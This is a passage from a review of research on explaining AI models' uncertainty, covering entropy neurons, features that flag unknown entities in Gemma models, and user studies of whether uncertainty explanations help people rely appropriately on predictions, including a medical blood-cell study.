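In simplified form, normalisation divides the state by its length. Suppose the useful part has a length of 3, and an entropy neuron adds 4 in a perpendicular direction that the logits ignore. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so the normalised length of the useful part falls from 1 to 0.6. With two possible tokens, a logit difference of 2.20 becomes 1.32, and the model's confidence falls from 90% to 79%. This resembles temperature scaling, except that the network can adjust the strength of the effect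 for each token.

To test this explanation, the researchers fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 at their average activation and measured the change in the loss. They then repeated the test with normalisation held fixed. This did not significantly alter the results for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, however, the change in the loss was much smaller, and in some cases most of it disappeared. An attribution that counts only a neuron's direct contribution to the logits would therefore miss most of an entropy neuron's effect.

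Entropy neurons show how a model lowers its confidence, but not which words in the prompt cause it to. Stolfo and colleagues found one such cause, repeated text. When a passage repeats, a model tends to predict that the repetition will continue, and the entropy neurons reduce its confidence in this prediction, which limits the loss when the repetition breaks off. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether these neurons regulate copying from the prompt when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training.

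More recently, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) connected the entropy of a model's output to how surprising its input is. The paper identifies directions in the model's internal state that represent how unexpected a token was. Pushing the state towards high surprise raised the output's entropy, and pushing it towards low surprise lowered it. This is evidence of a causal link, because the intervention changed the representation of surprise without changing the text.

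### Names the model does not recognise

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal features that respond to specific words in the prompt. They asked the Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

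One feature was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both showed this pattern across all four types of name, and the researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also changed the features' strength to see whether the model's behaviour depended on them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. The model declined to answer a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer after they strengthened the "known" feature. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Because the interventions were about twice the size of the model's normal internal state,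 they show that the features can control refusals but not how much they do so in ordinary use.

These features detect a source of uncertainty that ShaQ is not designed to find. "Wilson Brown" may need no clarification as a name, but the model has no facts about him. The "unknown" feature is active at the end of the name, so a developer can see where in the prompt the problem lies. A user can correct a misspelled name such as "Michael Joordan", but rewording will not help if the model has learned nothing about the person.

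## Do people decide better when told why a model is unsure?

Telling a user that an unfamiliar name made the model uncertain helps only if the user then acts differently. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers need to know the correct answers, include cases the model gets wrong, and record what people decide with and without the explanation.

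How often people agree with the model is a poor measure of how well they decide. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. If it chooses between only two classes, anyone who overrides a wrong prediction gets the right answer. The table gives invented results for three groups of users.

| Group | Follow the model when it is right (80 cases) | Follow it when it is wrong (20 cases) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
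|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 12 | 84 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 78 | 18 | 96 | 80 |
| Informative explanation | 78 | 6 | 84 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement by 12 cases and leaves the number of correct decisions where it was. The informative one does the reverse.

Reported trust, satisfaction and understanding are even less direct measures. People can trust a model more for bad reasons or like an explanation that taught them nothing. They can also learn exactly when a model will be unsure without learning whether its answer is right. Most of the experiments below measured one of these, or agreement, rather than appropriate reliance.

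### Showing the uncertainty without explaining it

In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate the monthly rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants made a first estimate from the floor area and number of bedrooms, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their estimate. One group saw only the prediction. The other four groups also saw a curve showing how probable each rent was. The curve was a narrow bell, a wide bell, skewed or two-peaked.

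The researchers conclude that the curves made people agree with the model more, whatever the shape, but their figures are less clear. The differences between the five groups in how close their final estimates came to the prediction were only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the groups did not differ significantly in how far they revised their first estimates. People who saw the narrow curve ended up closest to the prediction. Those who saw the wide or the two-peaked curve, which meant that the model was quite unsure, still ended up at least as close as people who saw no curve.

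Moving towards an uncertain prediction can be reasonable. Suppose the two peaks are at $2,000 and $2,500, the rent is equally likely to be either, and the model predicts the average, $2,250. A rent of $2,250 is very unlikely, but guessing it always gives an error of $250. Guessing $2,000 gives an error of either zero or $500, so the average error is also $250. The experiment cannot distinguish sensible agreement from excessive agreement, because the researchers drew the curves by hand and paid bonuses as if the model's predictions were the true rents. This made following the model correct for all seven apartments.

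*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently when a model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the model's estimated probability that the borrower would repay. Each person judged 20 cases and learned each outcome.

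Calibration reduced the network's expected calibration error from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans. Yet people's ratings followed the calibrated probabilities about as closely as the uncalibrated ones.

This result is weaker evidence about calibration than it seems. The researchers used correlation to measure how closely people followed the model, and their calibration method changes the size of the probabilities but not their order. Someone who rated every case in proportion to the stated probability would correlate almost perfectly with the model whether or not its probabilities were calibrated. As in the earlier clinic example, calibration matters when a decision depends on a fixed threshold, and correlation barely reflects whether people end up on the right side of it.

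A correction based on prospect theory did raise the correlation. According to this theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the settings Nizri and colleagues used, people would treat a stated 90% as about 79%. The correction compensates by exaggerating the probabilities, so it displays a calibrated 79% as 93%. The ratings followed these exaggerated numbers more closely, but Nizri and colleagues did not test whether people made better decisions. Reported trust hardly differed between the methods, except that it was lowest when the outcomes were unrelated to the predictions.

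### Can people predict when the model will be unsure?

Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be sure. Given an input on which the model is unsure, CLUE finds a similar one on which it is sure. Forty graduate students in machine learning each answered 18 questions, half about law students' grades and half about reoffending. Each question showed one case on which the model was unsure and one on which it was sure, and asked whether the model would be sure about a third.

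In one question, the model was unsure about a man under 25 who had reoffended before and had one prior conviction. It was sure about another young man who had not reoffended and had no prior convictions. The third man had neither as well, but all three were of different races, so the participants had to work out which difference between the first two men had removed the uncertainty.

The students were in four groups of ten, and each group saw certain cases from a different source.

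| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Other people, who chose a similar case | 62.2% |
| Random choice from the test set | 61.7% |
| One step along the gradient of the uncertainty | 52.8% |

The average student answered about 15 of the 18 questions correctly with CLUE and 11 with a random case. The p-values are tiny, but the test assumes that the answers are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that they may not be. Students did worse with the gradient than with a random case, so a bad explanation of uncertainty can leave users with a false idea of the model.

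These students predicted whether the model would be sure, not whether it would be right. A user can see how sure the model is about the present case by reading its uncertainty score. CLUE improved the students' ability to predict the score for new cases, which is more useful to a developer than to a doctor with one patient.

In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) reported a larger test with a simpler model. They recruited 180 people online, half for a task about incomes and half for one about employees leaving a company. Their explanations showed how the model's confidence varied when details of a case were changed without changing the model's decision. In one example, the model predicted that a person earned less than $50,000, and its confidence was 57.8% for a service worker, 42.1% for a skilled specialist and 30.1% for a manager. Confidence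 here is the difference between the two class probabilities, so 57.8% corresponds to a probability of 79%.

For each task, 30 people saw such examples in a table, 30 saw a graph of how confidence varied with one feature, and 30 saw no explanation. Everyone answered ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident about, then rated their trust in the model. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), gives the effect sizes separately. Each effect size compares one type of explanation with no explanation, and zero means no difference.

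| Task | Understanding, table | Understanding, graph | Trust, table | Trust, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Employees leaving | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

All eight differences are statistically significant. But the people without an explanation saw only the predicted class, so part of the gain in understanding may come from seeing confidence values rather than from the explanation. Testing a group that saw only the confidence of each original case would have shown how much. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, since nobody checked whether that trust was justified. Le and colleagues leave the effect on decisions to future work.

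Participants also gave reasons for their answers, and these show how people misread counterfactuals. In one question, the model's confidence that an employee would leave rose steadily as the daily pay rate fell. The explanation included an example with a rate of 400, and the options were 200, 201 and 247. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, although the trend pointed to 200. Such people looked for the most similar example instead of the pattern. Graphs made the pattern clearer, but their users were often unwilling to extend it. Graph users declined to answer 15 times because a value lay outside the displayed range, while table users did so three times.

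### When the input itself is uncertain

A model's explanation may also depend on an unreliable measurement. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, compared two ways to handle this in ordinary feature attributions. Show draws the range of scores a feature could have given its measurement error. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a measured value of 10 ± 1, its score is 20 ± 2. Suppress penalises reliance on uncertain measurements when it computes the explanation, which moves some of the credit to other features. In an example about wine, Suppress lowered the score for alcohol content, which had a margin of error of one percentage point, from +2.5 to +1.3.

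In a controlled experiment, Show helped people understand the system but slowed them down and did not improve their decisions. Suppress improved decision quality, trust and confidence. People who tolerate uncertainty well made decisions closer to the system's when they saw the ranges, so the same display can affect users differently.

This experiment measured the quality of decisions more directly than the others described so far. However, it concerned known measurement error and its effect on the explanation, not the network's own uncertainty about its prediction. Users made better decisions with the version that hid some of the uncertainty, although they could switch back to the original scores. This suggests that showing more information about uncertainty doesn't always help.

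### A medical method that divides up its own doubt

In August 2026, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, tested explanations of a network's uncertainty on medical experts. Their method, egRUE, differs from the four main approaches in that it neither differentiates an entropy nor compares the members of an ensemble. It measures how well the network's internal representation preserves the input, in four steps:

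1. The first part of the classifier, the encoder, compresses the input into a short list of numbers, from which the rest of the classifier makes its prediction.
2. A separate network, the decoder, learns from the training data to reconstruct the input from the same list. It should reconstruct familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly.
3. An ordinary attribution method scores each feature's contribution to the prediction. Dropping the signs and dividing by the total turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.
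4. Each feature's reconstruction error, multiplied by its weight, is its uncertainty score. The sum of these scores is the uncertainty of the prediction:

u = Σ_j w_j · |x_j − x̂_j|

Here x̂_j is the reconstructed value of feature j. Suppose two features have reconstruction errors of 0.2 and 0.6, and their contributions to the prediction are 3 and −1. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying each error by its weight gives both features a score of 0.15, for a total uncertainty of 0.30.

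In one of the paper's cases, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but had a good diet. The uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist replied that a yes-or-no answer was not enough without knowing how much the man smoked. An explanation should prompt this kind of response, but the score means only that the decoder reconstructed the feature badly and that the prediction depended on it. The oncologist supplied the idea that the feature was too coarse, and the paper does not test whether adding the number of cigarettes would have corrected the prediction.

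egRUE did well as a warning signal. On four medical datasets, its AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, and none of the seven alternatives scored higher. On the colorectal cancer data, its AUROC only tied with that of plain entropy, and entropy correlated more strongly with the model's errors (0.70 against 0.60). The paper also proves that the prediction error lies between two multiples of the uncertainty, but the proof assumes linear, invertible layers, which ordinary image classifiers do not have.

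The formula can fail in two ways. It could give a low uncertainty score to a familiar input with conflicting evidence. In the earlier two-feature model, the input (2, −1.5) lies well within the training range, so a decoder might reconstruct it exactly. The formula would then score its uncertainty as zero, although the model gives the other class a probability of 38%. The formula can also miss an anomaly in a feature with a small weight. In the gas turbine data described earlier, the inlet temperature never varied, so it had little effect on the prediction. If it suddenly changed, the decoder might fail to reconstruct it, but its small weight would keep it out of the explanation.

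### Five experts and nine blood cells

Wang and colleagues tested the explanations on five medical experts, who judged a model's classifications of blood cells. There were nine questions, three of each kind:

| Model's prediction | Uncertainty | Responses from five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Low | 15 |
| Wrong | High | 15 |
| Wrong | Low | 15 |

The experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw a map of the regions that contributed to the uncertainty. The researchers asked whether the map had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence in the prediction, and why.

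When the experts saw only the uncertainty score, they still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%). But half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so the score itself was misleading for those.

The maps tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where confidence rose in four of the 15 responses. In all four, the experts explained that the map matched their own sources of uncertainty about the cell. They apparently assumed that a model was competent if its uncertainty came from the right details, but a model can focus on the right part of a nucleus and still misclassify the cell.

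Wang and colleagues present these four responses as partly reassuring because the experts had reasons for them. But they are failures of appropriate reliance, because confidence moved in the wrong direction.

The study's design limits what the other results can show. The researchers did not ask again whether the experts agreed with the prediction, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mistaken agreements the maps would have reversed. The study had no comparison group that took a second look at the image without the maps. It also included no correct predictions with high uncertainty, where a map that emphasizes the sources of uncertainty might lead an expert to reject a correct diagnosis. Without these cases, an explanation that merely reinforced the uncertainty score, by lowering experts' confidence when the score was high and raising their confidence when it was low, would look helpful for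 the first two kinds of question.

The small number of participants also limits the evidence. Even if the 30 responses were independent, an observed 40% would be compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 58%. They are not independent, because they come from five experts and six images. One expert who always agreed with the model would account for half of the 12 agreements. Even if the maps had helped all five experts, that would be weak evidence about experts in general, because if the maps helped only 55% of such experts, all five people in a group this size would still benefit about one time in twenty.

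The study shows that medical experts sometimes accept wrong predictions despite seeing an uncertainty score, and that an explanation of the uncertainty can make them more confident in an error. With five participants, it cannot show how often either happens.

### Does any explanation make wrong answers more acceptable?

A common worry is that simply showing an explanation makes a model look competent, so people accept more of its answers, right or wrong. The experiments give this some support. In the study by Le and colleagues, trust rose in all four comparisons between an explanation and none, without any evidence that the increase was justified. The four responses to the blood cells are more direct evidence, because the predictions were wrong and the experts said the explanation was the reason for their confidence.

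However, the maps tended to lower confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty, which suggests that not every explanation has this effect. Other studies also count against a general effect. Nizri and colleagues report that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found no noticeable effect of explaining individual predictions on how well people's trust matched the model's performance. Showing the model's confidence improved that match but was not enough to improve joint decisions. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Barbosa and colleagues, in which adding class probabilities to image classifications sometimes made people more sceptical.

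The evidence better fits a narrower worry, that an explanation of uncertainty is most likely to mislead people when the model is confidently wrong. The low uncertainty score then gives no warning, and a sensible-looking map makes the model seem more competent. A map can highlight the right region even when there is little uncertainty to divide among the input features. A rule proposed by Antorán and colleagues suggests one precaution, which is to explain uncertainty only when it is high. The experts would then not have seen the four maps that misled them, but they would also have missed the maps that raised their confidence in correct predictions. An ordinary explanation of the prediction might also have misled them in another way.

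An experiment could test whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. One group would see the real uncertainty map, and another would see a placebo, such as the map of a different blood cell. A third would see only the uncertainty score, and a fourth only the prediction. All four groups would judge right and wrong predictions at both high and low uncertainty, and give their own diagnosis before and after seeing the model's output. If the placebo raised acceptance of wrong predictions as much as the real map did, the mere presence of an explanation would be enough to make people accept errors. If only the real map helped people override errors without also rejecting correct predictions, its content would have helped them judge when to rely on the model.
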